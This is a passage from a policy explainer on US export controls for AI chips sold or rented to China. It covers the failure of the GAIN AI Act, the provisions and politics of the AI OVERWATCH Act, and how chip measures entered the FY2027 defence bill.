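Another objection is that Chinese companies will turn to providers outside the United States. That would be a serious problem for a rule that covered only American cloud companies, but the November rule applies to the chips, whoever owns them. A Malaysian provider with Nvidia chips needs a licence for any rental that would require one from Microsoft. To avoid the rule legally, a large Chinese customer would need a provider with chips outside American control, and Huawei has shelved its plans to sell such chips abroad.

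BIS can more easily investigate a company with offices and assets in the United States, so some business may go to foreign providers that ask fewer questions. Nvidia could help by refusing to supply those providers. Faisal reports that on 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use software that can track their processors for American government audits. Tracking a processor does not by itself identify who is using it.

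### Is renting safer than selling?

Some people would rather let China rent chips than buy them, because the owner can cut off access, for instance in a crisis over Taiwan. The Chinese armed forces would also have good reason not to put secret data on a computer that an American company controls.

This argument works better for inference than for training. If a Chinese company serves millions of users from rented chips, losing access would hurt it immediately. But once a company has trained a model on rented chips and downloaded the weights, cutting off its access only prevents it from training the next one there. A large training run may take only a couple of months, so the provider would have to notice and act within that time.

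The comparison also depends on what the United States would otherwise do. Renting out an H200 is safer than selling it, yet since January 2026 BIS has offered case-by-case review for H200 sales to China, and it now also restricts large rentals of the chip elsewhere. It is hard to justify both policies together on security grounds. The United States does not normally allow Blackwell chips to be sold to China, so renting them out gives Chinese developers better chips than they could legally buy. The ability to cut off access has to be weighed against the models those developers could train before losing it.

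The November rule leaves room for a compromise because it requires licences for rentals instead of banning them. BIS could approve rentals only from American-run data centres that keep records of use and block large downloads. Chinese companies could then run models on the chips but would find it much harder to train one and download it.

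## Why did the GAIN AI Act and other early bills fail?

No bill to restrict chip sales introduced in Congress in 2024 or 2025 had become law by 9 December 2026. The GAIN AI Act came closest in its first year. The Senate passed it as part of the defence bill in October 2025, but House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final text two months later.

### American customers first

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have let companies sell advanced AI chips to China only after American customers had a chance to buy them. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren filed it in September 2025 as an amendment to the defence bill. Warren said in the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage* that small businesses and startups should not have to "wait in line behind China's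 tech giants".

Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced a revised version as a separate bill, S. 3150, on 6 November. Under the text of S. 3150, a company that wanted to sell chips to a buyer with headquarters or a parent company in China would have had to

1. publish a notice and give Americans at least 15 business days to ask for the chips;
2. give preference to any American who asked for some or all of them and took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days;
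3. certify that it had no backlog of American orders for those chips, or for comparable ones that depended on similar supplies or production lines;
4. certify that it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing a backlog, or reducing production capacity for Americans, over the next 12 months; and
5. certify that it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms.

If the seller did not provide the certification, BIS would have had to deny the licence.

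A single late order of any size could count as a backlog if it was properly documented and the seller could not fill it within the normal delivery time. Suppose a university in Ohio orders eight B200s, which normally take six months to arrive, and Nvidia tells it to wait nine. If BIS considered the H200 comparable, because both chips need TSMC's factories and high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia could not certify a sale of 75,000 H200s to Alibaba until it had dealt with the university's order. Nvidia could easily hurry one small order, but it would have had to clear every late American order at the same time, and during a shortage there would nearly always be another.

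The definition also had a weakness that helped sellers during a long shortage. If 12-month waits became normal, an order that took 12 months would no longer have counted as late. The fourth condition would then have mattered most, and it depended on the seller's own forecast.

### The industry's objections

Punchbowl News' *Inside the Hill's chips clashes* reported that the amendment surprised much of Washington's technology industry. Within days, the Semiconductor Industry Association complained in *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act* (Neuffer, 2025) that the measure had skipped committee review and that companies would be unable to comply. The November bill dealt with most of the letter's specific objections.

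| Objection | September amendment | November bill |
|---|---|---|
| It would require licences for more than 140 additional countries | A licence for any country outside three lists of allies and partners | A licence only for buyers linked to countries of concern |
| It would cover chips for games consoles | Any chip above set limits on processing or data speed | Only chips designed or marketed for data centres |
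| Any American could block a sale by showing interest | A request to buy earned preference | The American also had to take steps to complete the purchase |
| Sellers would have to publish confidential information | The public notice had to give the price and quantity | Sellers could keep prices, customers and contract terms secret |

Both sides misstated what the September text would do. Neuffer wrote that BIS would presumptively deny any licence application without the certification, but the Congressional Record shows that the certification applied only to exports to countries under an American arms embargo and to countries that hosted, or planned to host, an embargoed country's military or intelligence facilities. Supporters said the amendment placed no restrictions on partners and allies, but chip exports to a friendly country that was not on the three lists, such as Malaysia, would have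 needed a licence. Americans would not have had first refusal on those chips.

The September amendment also covered chips with memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. That would have included the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay below the limits on processing power. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the act would restrict older chips that posed no threat to American security.

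The November bill would also have helped large American cloud companies. A company that BIS designated as "trusted" could have sent chips to its own data centres in most countries without a licence, provided it did not put most of its computing power abroad. Amazon and Microsoft liked the changes, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Both are among Nvidia's largest customers, so they would also have gained from getting chips ahead of Chinese competitors.

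The White House stepped up its campaign against the measure that month, even though the sponsors had made it narrower and easier to follow. The White House therefore probably objected mainly to limiting sales to China at all.

### Were Chinese sales delaying American orders?

An Nvidia spokesperson said in September 2025 that the GAIN AI Act was meant to solve "a problem that does not exist", the Daily Caller News Foundation later reported. The company said it would not deprive American customers of chips, and its public statements suggested that supply was not constrained.

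Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025), which the conservative think tank American Compass also signed, responded by quoting Jensen Huang, who had told investors less than two weeks earlier, "Everything's sold out." The letter argued that chips for China use the same scarce memory, packaging and other inputs as chips for Americans, so making more for China can leave fewer for Americans. It added that if Nvidia had plenty of chips, the bill would hardly affect the company, because it could fill its American orders and then export the rest.

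This is a good reply to Nvidia's claim, but it leaves out some drawbacks. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) points out that a Chinese buyer would negotiate knowing that an American buyer could take the chips at the last minute, and might therefore offer less or go to another supplier. Officials could also decide after an unexpected shortage that the seller should have foreseen it.

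Brookings also argued that American companies were short of electricity rather than chips, and quoted executives from Amazon and Microsoft saying so. But if that were true, Americans would have had little reason to claim chips meant for China, and most of the sales could have gone ahead. Amazon and Microsoft supported the bill anyway, which suggests they expected either to want the chips or to benefit from the exemption for trusted companies.

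The supporters' letter made a plausible case that chip sales to China would delay American orders, but it did not identify any order that had been delayed. Outsiders could not easily check Nvidia's assurances either.

### Into the defence bill and out again

Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, included the GAIN AI Act in a large package of changes to the defence bill. *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), a note by the law firm Akin, reports that David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to remove the act. The administration was concerned that it would undermine the strategy of filling world markets with American technology and conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* reports that Sacks thought keeping Chinese companies "hooked on American chips" mattered more than limiting sales.

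Senators kept the GAIN AI Act in the defence bill. They agreed to Wicker's package by unanimous consent on 9 October and passed the bill by 77 votes to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). That vote was on the whole bill, so it is weak evidence of how many senators would have supported the GAIN AI Act by itself.

The House had passed its own defence bill a month earlier without a similar measure. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, had offered one as an amendment and introduced it as a separate bill on 31 October. The leaders of the two armed services committees then agreed on a single text without setting up a formal conference committee.

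In November the White House's Office of Legislative Affairs joined Sacks's effort. Officials phoned important members of Congress, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, and told them to oppose the measure, Axios reported. The act's supporters had presented it as an "America first" policy, which Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) described as an attempt to appeal to the administration.

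Nvidia was also lobbying against the bill, spending "literally millions of dollars" in Washington, according to Banks. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* describes Huang visiting the Capitol on 3 December and speaking to reporters outside the House speaker's office. By then the negotiators had left the measure out of the defense bill. Huang, who also met Trump, called this a wise decision, according to Particle.news' *Congress Leaves GAIN AI Out of Defense Bill*.

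The armed services leaders released the final text of the bill, without the GAIN AI Act, on 8 December, the same day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The House passed it by 312 votes to 112. The Senate passed it on 17 December by 77 votes to 20, the same totals as in October, when the bill still included the GAIN AI Act.

### Who killed it?

The White House and Nvidia both lobbied against the measure, and the negotiators then dropped it. The negotiators did not publish their reasons, so it is hard to say whose lobbying mattered, or whether it was decisive.

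The GAIN AI Act was only in the Senate's version of the defence bill, which put it at a disadvantage but probably wasn't enough to defeat it by itself. The FIGHT China Act, which would limit American investment in Chinese technology, was also only in the Senate's version, yet Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025) reported that negotiators were expected to keep that measure and drop the GAIN AI Act.

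The White House is a more likely direct cause of the GAIN AI Act's failure than Nvidia, which had opposed the act since September without stopping the Senate from passing it. After the Senate vote, the White House put its official lobbying office behind Sacks, and the decision moved to a small group of negotiators who also needed the support of House leaders. Both changes made White House opposition more effective. Nvidia may have had its greatest influence through the White House. Axios reported that Huang had persuaded important officials that the country gained when an American company served the Chinese market.

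The idea behind the GAIN AI Act survived in a weaker form. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) says the January 2026 rule on the H200 included the act's core principles. Exporters must certify that American customers will not lose out, but they do not have to offer the chips to Americans first, so American customers have no direct way to check an exporter's claim.

That kind of certification did not stop BIS from approving more than 879,000 chips by May 2026. Public notice might have made the GAIN AI Act stricter in practice if American companies wanted the chips.

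### The bills that stopped earlier

The Secure and Feasible Exports (SAFE) Chips Act would have taken a simpler approach by writing the existing limits on sales to China into law. According to Particle.news, it would have blocked sales of the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips for 30 months. Particle.news' *White House Urges Congress to Reject GAIN AI Export Curbs* names Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat who also sponsored the GAIN AI Act, as the bill's leader.

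Senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act in early December 2025, and it seems to have gone no further. No reason is documented, but the timing was poor because negotiators had nearly finished the defence bill, and within days Trump announced the H200 sales that the act was meant to prevent. Supporters of controls soon turned to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* places in the same "legislative family".

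A group of House Democrats wanted to require Congress's approval for chip sales to China. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois introduced the *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* in August 2025 with Ami Bera of California. The bill would have barred companies from exporting advanced AI chips to China unless the commerce secretary approved the sale and Congress then passed a joint resolution approving it. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii proposed the same rule as an amendment to the House's defence bill.

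Requiring Congress to approve each sale is much stricter than letting it block one, because the sale fails if Congress does nothing. BIS expected its January 2026 rule to bring in 100 more licence applications a year. If BIS approved only a quarter of them, Congress would have to pass 25 joint resolutions a year, each with the agreement of both chambers and normally the president's signature. In practice, the approval requirement would have come close to a ban.

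Krishnamoorthi's bill went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Tokuda's proposal did not become law. The House debate rules allowed votes only on amendments from an approved list, so Republican leaders controlled which proposals members could consider. A Democratic plan to take licensing decisions away from a Republican president probably had little chance, but there is no public explanation of why it failed.

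What happened to Gregory Meeks's bill is clearer evidence of how much a chairman's support matters. In December 2025 Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, introduced a bill to ban sales of the most advanced AI chips, including the H200, to countries of concern. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act the same month. By 21 January the committee had amended and approved Mast's bill but had not taken up Meeks's, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Meeks supported Mast's bill and praised Mast's work on a compromise, so he may have been content to let his own bill wait.

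The Remote Access Security Act got further in the previous Congress but ran out of time. The House passed it in September 2024, which left the Senate Banking Committee less than four months to act, with a national election in the middle. Its supporters then needed 16 months to get a new version to the same point.

### Why chip bills stall

A committee chairman can stop a bill by not scheduling a vote, without opposing it in public. Outsiders often can't tell whether the chairman dislikes the bill, has other priorities or is waiting for a better version. The Senate Banking Committee received the GAIN AI Act in November 2025, and in March 2026 Banks, who sits on the committee, was still calling for Congress to pass stricter controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Controls Must Pass Congress, China Hawk Banks Urges* (2026).

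Lawmakers can try to attach a measure to the defence bill when a committee is slow to act on it. In Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025), a technology lobbyist called the bill "the last train leaving the station" that year. But the armed services leaders who negotiate the bill normally consult the committees responsible for a measure's subject before accepting it. For export controls, those are House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, and an objection from either chairman can keep a measure out.

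Neuffer sent copies of his letter to the senior Republican and Democrat on each of seven committees. One of them, Warren, had written the GAIN AI Act amendment with Banks. Any of the others might have objected to it, but public reports do not show whether any asked for its removal, so a committee veto remains only a possible cause of its failure.

White House opposition is better documented. Vetoing a defence bill over one provision means rejecting everything else in it, and the veto may not work. The Congressional Research Service lists six fiscal years since the late 1970s in which defence bills became law despite a veto. A president who objects to one measure therefore has good reason to get it removed during negotiations, before members vote on the final text.

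Delay helps opponents because every unfinished bill expires when a Congress ends, as the remote access bill did. The separate versions of the GAIN AI Act will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress acts first. But the end of a Congress usually explains only when a bill died, not why. The GAIN AI Act failed in December 2025 with more than a year left, and its sponsors used the time to work on another bill. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Warren described the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which she was preparing with Banks, as a "re-work" of their earlier bill.

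Supporters were also better prepared the second time. The GAIN AI Act had been added to the Senate's defence bill without a committee vote in either chamber. By July 2026, when senators were getting ready to add three chip measures to the next defence bill, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of all three, according to *Tech* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026).

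## What would the AI OVERWATCH Act change?

BIS currently decides which AI chips China may buy and can change those decisions without asking Congress. The AI OVERWATCH Act would forbid BIS from licensing the most powerful chips for China and require it to give Congress 30 days' notice before licensing weaker ones. The bill's best-known provision, which would let Congress block a sale, is probably its weakest. The ban and the promises BIS would have to make about each buyer would constrain the government more.

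Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in December 2025. The committee approved an amended version on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present.

The amendments made the bill much stricter. Under Mast's original version, BIS could have licensed any chip, even a Blackwell, after notifying Congress. The committee's version has two tiers of chips, Khawam explains, and BIS must refuse every licence for the upper tier. In June 2026 Mast filed a text with the same structure as a proposed amendment to the defence bill. The exact limits below come from that text.

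### Which chips could China still buy?

The bill calls lower-tier chips "covered" and upper-tier chips "restricted". A data-centre chip is restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, the same threshold BIS set in its January 2026 rule. It is also restricted if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is 21 or more. The H200's density is about 19.4, so it stays just inside the lower tier.

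| Chip | TPP | What BIS would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Notify Congress, because the chip has fast memory |
| H200 | 15,832 | Notify Congress |
| MI325X | About 20,920 | Notify Congress |
| B200 | 36,000 | Refuse |
| B300 | 54,000 | Refuse |
| Any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 | 4,800 or more | Refuse |

Like BIS's 2023 rule, the bill covers the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in a restricted country. Its countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The secretary of state may add any other country under an American arms embargo.

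The last row of the table is meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H800 and the H20. If a new chip reaches any existing threshold in control list entry 3A090, BIS must refuse to license it. Nvidia therefore could not sell China a new chip with a TPP of 5,000, but it could still get a licence for the H200, even though its TPP is three times as high.

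The clause has a gap because its ban thresholds cover processing performance and density but not memory. A chip launched in 2027 with the H20's specifications would fall below every threshold. Its fast memory would still make it a covered chip, so BIS could license it after notifying Congress. The chip would be slow for training but useful to Chinese companies for inference.

Over time, the clause would turn most of the notice system into a ban. Nvidia will eventually stop making the H200, and its replacement will be a new chip. Within a few years, BIS would have to refuse licences for nearly every data-centre AI chip on the market with a TPP above 4,800.

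### What would BIS have to promise?

Before approving a sale of covered chips, BIS would have to send the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee the application and the proposed licence, including the buyer's name, the number of chips and the conditions. It would also have to certify that

- there are enforceable ways to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support a country of concern's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber-enabled capabilities, even indirectly;
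- the sale will not harm the American defence industrial base, including the supply of chips and high-bandwidth memory to American customers;
- the sale will not reduce the American advantage in total computing power over the buyer's country; and
- the sale will not harm national security.

As part of the first certification, BIS would have to confirm that the government has no information indicating that the buyer supports those capabilities. BIS probably could not truthfully confirm this for Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The same problem would arise with Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. Together with Tencent, they account for 31 per cent of the chips BIS had approved by May 2026.

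The promise about computing power is even harder to keep if read literally. Selling 75,000 H200s to Alibaba would add nearly 3 per cent to the total compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies use, which would slightly reduce the American advantage.

An administration that wanted to sell chips could interpret the bill's wording more loosely. BIS would write its own certifications, and courts have little power to review its decisions. But BIS would have to attach its analysis to each certification, and the director of national intelligence could add a different assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI. Officials who issued a certification for Tencent could expect to defend it at a hearing.

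### What would happen to licences already granted?

The bill would cancel every existing licence for covered chips going to countries of concern, including licences issued under the January 2026 rule. Nvidia had delivered only a fraction of the chips BIS had approved by May when autumn came, so cancellation would affect many of them. It might have little effect on the 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong, because those chips have already left American control.

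BIS would then have to deny each new application for covered chips within one business day. The denials would continue until 14 days after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", which the Commerce Department would write with the Defense, State and Energy Departments and the White House science office. The bill sets no deadline for this plan. Congress would not have to approve it, so an administration eager to resume sales could quickly submit a plan with little detail.

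One required part of the strategy could still be valuable, because the government would have to say whether China would cut back its own chip production if it could buy American chips, as David Sacks and Jensen Huang suggest when they argue for selling. It would also have to estimate, as far as possible, what China could do in AI using only chips made in its own factories with its own equipment. Commerce has defended the H200 sales, so its answers might be no more neutral than Nvidia's, but Congress could at least compare them with the evidence.

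### What would American cloud companies get?

The bill would loosen one set of controls by letting any cloud company that BIS designates as a "trusted United States person" send covered chips to its own data centres in most countries without a licence. The November 2025 version of the GAIN AI Act would do the same. Khawam names Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle as likely candidates and suggests that the aim is to get allies to build on American technology before they turn to Chinese suppliers.

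To qualify, a company would have to

- keep at least half of its computing power in the United States;
- have no more than 10 per cent of its ownership in the hands of entities based in countries of concern;
- meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and remote access;
- check who its customers are; and
- pass a yearly audit or formally attest that it complies.

The exemption depends on who owns and controls the chips, regardless of who rents them, so its effect on Chinese customers would depend heavily on how strict BIS made the customer checks. A Malaysian cloud company would get no exemption, though BIS would have to consider extending the scheme to some allied countries.

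### Could Congress stop a sale?

For covered chips, the House text lets Congress block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. Suppose the bill is law and BIS tells the two committees on Monday 5 April 2027 that it plans to let Nvidia sell 75,000 H200s to Alibaba. If the president wants the sale and Congress doesn't, events might go like this:

1. On 5 April the 30 days begin. A member introduces a resolution against the sale.
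2. By 19 April the House and Senate have both passed it, which would be extremely fast.
3. On 30 April the president vetoes it. The Constitution gives the president ten days to decide, not counting Sundays, and this president uses all of them.
4. On 3 and 4 May both chambers try to override the veto.
5. On 5 May, if either attempt has failed, BIS can issue the licence.

Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. If every member voted, that would be 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators alone could uphold the veto and let the sale proceed.

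The timetable is so tight because a resolution counts only if Congress "enacts" it within the 30 days, and a vetoed resolution isn't enacted until both chambers have overridden the veto. To allow for the summer recess, the bill requires BIS to give 60 days' notice between 10 July and 7 September. But the deadline for the resolution stays at 30 days, which looks like a drafting mistake. As written, a resolution enacted on day 45 would come too late to block a licence under this clause.

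Opponents of a sale might not get a vote. The bill that Mast introduced in 2025 used the Senate procedure in the arms sales law, which limits debate so that a simple majority can pass a resolution. It also gave resolutions priority on the House floor once a committee had approved them. The June text leaves out both provisions, so a resolution would normally need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and a committee chairman could block it by not acting on it.

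Without those procedures, the clause gives Congress almost no new legal power. A joint resolution goes through the same steps as an ordinary bill, and Congress can already stop a chip sale by passing a bill.

Congress would gain information and time. In November 2026, the House committee published the licences that BIS had approved for Tencent and others at least six months earlier. Under the bill, the two committees would have known the buyers and quantities a month before the approvals. Members could have made both public, since the June text lets a resolution name the chip, the quantity and the buyer, but no other details of the licence. The administration might then have decided that approving 150,000 chips for Tencent was not worth a public dispute.

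### What happened with arms sales?

Mast modelled the notice procedure on the Arms Export Control Act, which has governed major American weapons sales since 1976. Under that law, the executive branch must notify Congress 30 days before approving a large sale, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies, and Congress can block the sale with a joint resolution.

Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions, according to Khawam, and none has stopped a sale, which suggests that resolutions against chip sales would fail too. But Congress has had more influence than that record shows, because officials changed, delayed or dropped some sales before formally notifying it.

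Most of the substantive review takes place in private. The State Department informally tells the committees about a proposed sale, typically 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. Committee staff ask for classified briefings and look into the buyer. A chairman or senior minority member who objects can place a "hold" on the sale. A 2020 inspector general's report found that the department generally does not send the formal notice during a hold. The two sides then negotiate.

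No law requires any of this. The executive branch cooperates partly to avoid a public fight that could embarrass a foreign partner, and partly because Congress might otherwise pass stricter rules. An administration can ignore a hold, as the Trump administration did in February 2025 for $8 billion of arms for Israel. In 2019, Trump's first administration used an emergency power to bypass congressional review of sales to Saudi Arabia.

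Khawam doubts that a similar custom would develop for chips, because the bill would constrain an administration that opposes its purpose. He also thinks writing holds into the law would be a mistake, because they work by being voluntary and confidential. Without holds, committees would have 30 days to judge a complicated transaction from scratch. They would have to do this about 25 times a year, under the earlier assumption about how many licences BIS might approve.

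The chip bill is stronger than its model in one respect, because it has no emergency power that would let a president skip the 30 days.

### Does the bill take too much power from the president?

Sacks reposted a social media post that called the bill an assault on presidential authority, adding the comment "Correct." Opponents argue that the Constitution puts the president in charge of foreign affairs and that Congress should not supervise individual sales.

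This is weak as a constitutional argument because Congress delegated the power to control chip exports in the first place. Congress has also banned exports directly. The Arms Export Control Act, for example, forbids weapons sales to countries that sponsor terrorism, though the president can waive that ban for essential national security reasons.

The procedure for blocking a sale is equally sound legally. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by a vote that bypasses the president. A joint resolution meets that requirement because it goes to the president for signature, and no court has struck down the similar procedure in the arms-sales law. But the president can veto the resolution, which makes it hard for Congress to block a sale the president wants.

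The practical version of the objection is stronger. Trump has negotiated with Xi over chips, and a legal ban would prevent him from offering Blackwells in return for rare earths, for example. Many supporters see this as the point of the bill, because they don't think the best chips should be up for negotiation.

Supporters have publicly presented the bill as helping Trump. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy group, says it would write his ban on Blackwell sales into law. That fairly describes the upper tier, where BIS already presumes that it will refuse licences, but not the provision that would cancel licences his administration had granted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) says the bill codifies important security requirements in the January rule, but Mast clearly disagreed with the sales, saying that Nvidia was asking to sell millions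 of chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent".

### Would the limits become outdated?

BIS could not change the bill's technical limits until 24 months after the administration submitted its strategy. After that, it would need a majority vote of an interagency committee, an updated strategy, 30 days' consultation with Congress and a finding that the change would not harm national security.

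Khawam worries that the ban would long outlast the reasons for it, because Congress rarely repeals laws. A chip with a TPP of 21,000 was near the top of the market in 2024. By 2030 it may be ordinary, and China may be making many chips that are as good. Nvidia would then lose sales without the ban denying China anything. He would rather apply the notice procedure to every chip, so that officials could quietly withdraw a sale when they learned that Congress objected.

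Supporters of a ban can cite the reversals of 2025 as an example of what happens under flexible rules. If a notice procedure had replaced the ban, the administration could have licensed Blackwells too, as long as 34 senators supported a veto. Khawam accepts that his alternative depends on an executive branch that treats congressional oversight as legitimate, and that the drafters probably concluded they could not count on one.

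The ban also has no emergency exception. This seems a minor fault, because it is hard to imagine an emergency that would require the United States to send its best AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

### How much delay would it cause?

Nvidia and AMD would have to wait at least 30 more days for each licence, and Chinese buyers would not know whether to rely on the order. But another month would make little difference to most orders, because the delays are already long. Nvidia said the H200 licences had taken more than half a year, and Beijing then held up many of the chips itself.

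The freeze on new licences could cause a much longer delay, because it would last until the administration finished its strategy. Companies would also have to reapply, with the new certifications, for sales that BIS had already approved.

### Who paid for the campaign against the bill?

A few days before the committee voted, about a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer, Brad Parscale and Ryan Fournier, attacked the bill on social media within two days of one another. Their posts used similar arguments and phrases, and two contained the same typo, a lower-case L in place of the "I" in "AI", which suggests someone copied and pasted from a shared source.

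Several of the posts wrongly said that this Republican bill was a Democratic scheme to let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" chip sales to China. Under the notice procedure, Congress could block sales but not approve them, and nobody could approve a restricted chip.

According to Khawam, the publication Model Republic documented the pattern and found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had previously organised paid political campaigns without disclosing the payments. It did not establish that anyone had paid for these posts, or identify a funder. It noted that Huang had publicly opposed the bill and that Nvidia could lose billions of dollars in sales.

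Mast went further and accused Huang and his "paid minions" of fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies. Nvidia had an obvious motive to support the campaign against the bill, but so did others who wanted to protect the president's control over chip sales. Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to the campaign, which had little visible effect on the committee, where only two members voted against the bill.

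### How does the Senate version differ?

Senator Jim Banks introduced his version on 30 April 2026. The Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists five cosponsors. With Banks, that made three Republicans and three Democrats. His bill as introduced has the same two tiers as Mast's, with the same limits, certifications and 30 days' notice, but it does not mention a joint resolution. The practical difference is small, because Congress could pass a joint resolution anyway and Mast's June text gave it no special procedure.

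Banks then got a revised version into the Senate's defence bill. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips. An article his office reposted in July reported that this was down from two years, which probably refers to the 24 months during which BIS could not change the limits.

The change could matter more than the six-month difference suggests. In the earlier texts, the ban had no end date, and BIS could relax it after 24 months only with the agreement of other agencies. If the new ban simply expires, BIS could start approving Blackwell exports without meeting those conditions. A ban that began in late December 2026 would end in June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office.

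Banks's summary also describes weaker certifications about buyers. BIS would have to certify that a sale would not break existing controls on users and uses. It approved Tencent under those controls, so it could presumably certify a sale to Tencent. The summary adds two useful conditions: a sale must not divert global chipmaking capacity or give unauthorised parties remote access.

### What is in the December text?

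The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the text released on 8 December 2026, includes a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the measure aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, so the ban seems to have survived in its shorter form.

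Faisal wrote four days before the release that the measure would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Shepardson and Freifeld's account of the released text supports this in general terms, since they write that one of its three chip measures would give Congress power over exports. The table compares the three earlier texts with these press accounts.

| | Mast's bill, December 2025 | Banks's bill, April 2026 | Mast's text, June 2026 | Defence text, December 2026, from press reports |
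|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class chips | Notice to Congress | Ban | Ban | Ban for at least 18 months |
| H200-class chips | Notice to Congress | Notice to Congress | Notice to Congress | 30 days for Congress to block a licence |
| Joint resolution | Yes, with a fast procedure | No clause | Yes, without a fast procedure | Procedure unclear |
| Existing licences | Cancelled | Cancelled | Cancelled | Unclear |
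| Stricter limits for new chips | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Exemption for trusted US companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The law's effect in its first year could depend on the answers in the last column. Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by mid-November. If the text cancels existing licences, the company would need new approvals to resume deliveries. If it doesn't, Nvidia could resume them under licences that BIS granted before Congress had any say.

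## How did chip controls get into the defence bill for 2027?

Congressional negotiators put three chip measures into the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, a year after they had left out the GAIN AI Act. The three are the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The MATCH Act would press American allies to stop selling China certain chipmaking machines. All three measures had wide support in Congress by July 2026. The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive in November probably helped keep them in the bill during the final negotiations.

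### From June to December

The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its version of the bill, S. 4784, to the full Senate in mid-June. The same month, Brian Mast, Bill Huizenga and Mike Lawler filed chip proposals as amendments to the House version. On 17 June, FDD Action (2026) published a letter from a coalition of groups that wanted Congress to review exports of advanced AI chips the way it reviews foreign arms sales, and to restrict Chinese-linked companies' remote use of American computing power.

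In the Senate, supporters planned to use a manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders assemble and senators usually adopt together. On 15 July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news article that Senator Jim Banks' office reposted, reported that the package would contain all three bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of each, and American Compass lists the votes.

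| Bill | What it would control | House Foreign Affairs vote, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales of advanced AI chips | 42–2 on 21 January |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggling, by tracking exported chips | 42–0 on 26 March |
| MATCH Act | Chipmaking equipment and its servicing | 36–8 on 22 April |

The defence bill was less certain to pass than usual because Democrats objected to its cost and to the war in Iran. On 14 July they stopped the Senate from starting debate on its version, so senators could not vote on the manager's amendment either. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), so the bill would have failed on a tie if two supporters had voted no.

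The House version of the defence bill probably did not contain the three chip bills. Three conservative groups, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, asked House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise to include the chip bills in the final version. The groups urged them to "join your Senate colleagues" and described the measures as part of the Senate package.

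The Senate never passed its version of the defence bill. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the text released on 8 December combined the committee's bill with the one the House had passed. The chip measures seem to have reached the final text without either full chamber voting on them. In 2025 the GAIN AI Act passed the Senate but still failed, so the agreement of leaders and committee chairmen seems to matter more at this stage than an earlier floor vote.

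### How the MATCH Act would work

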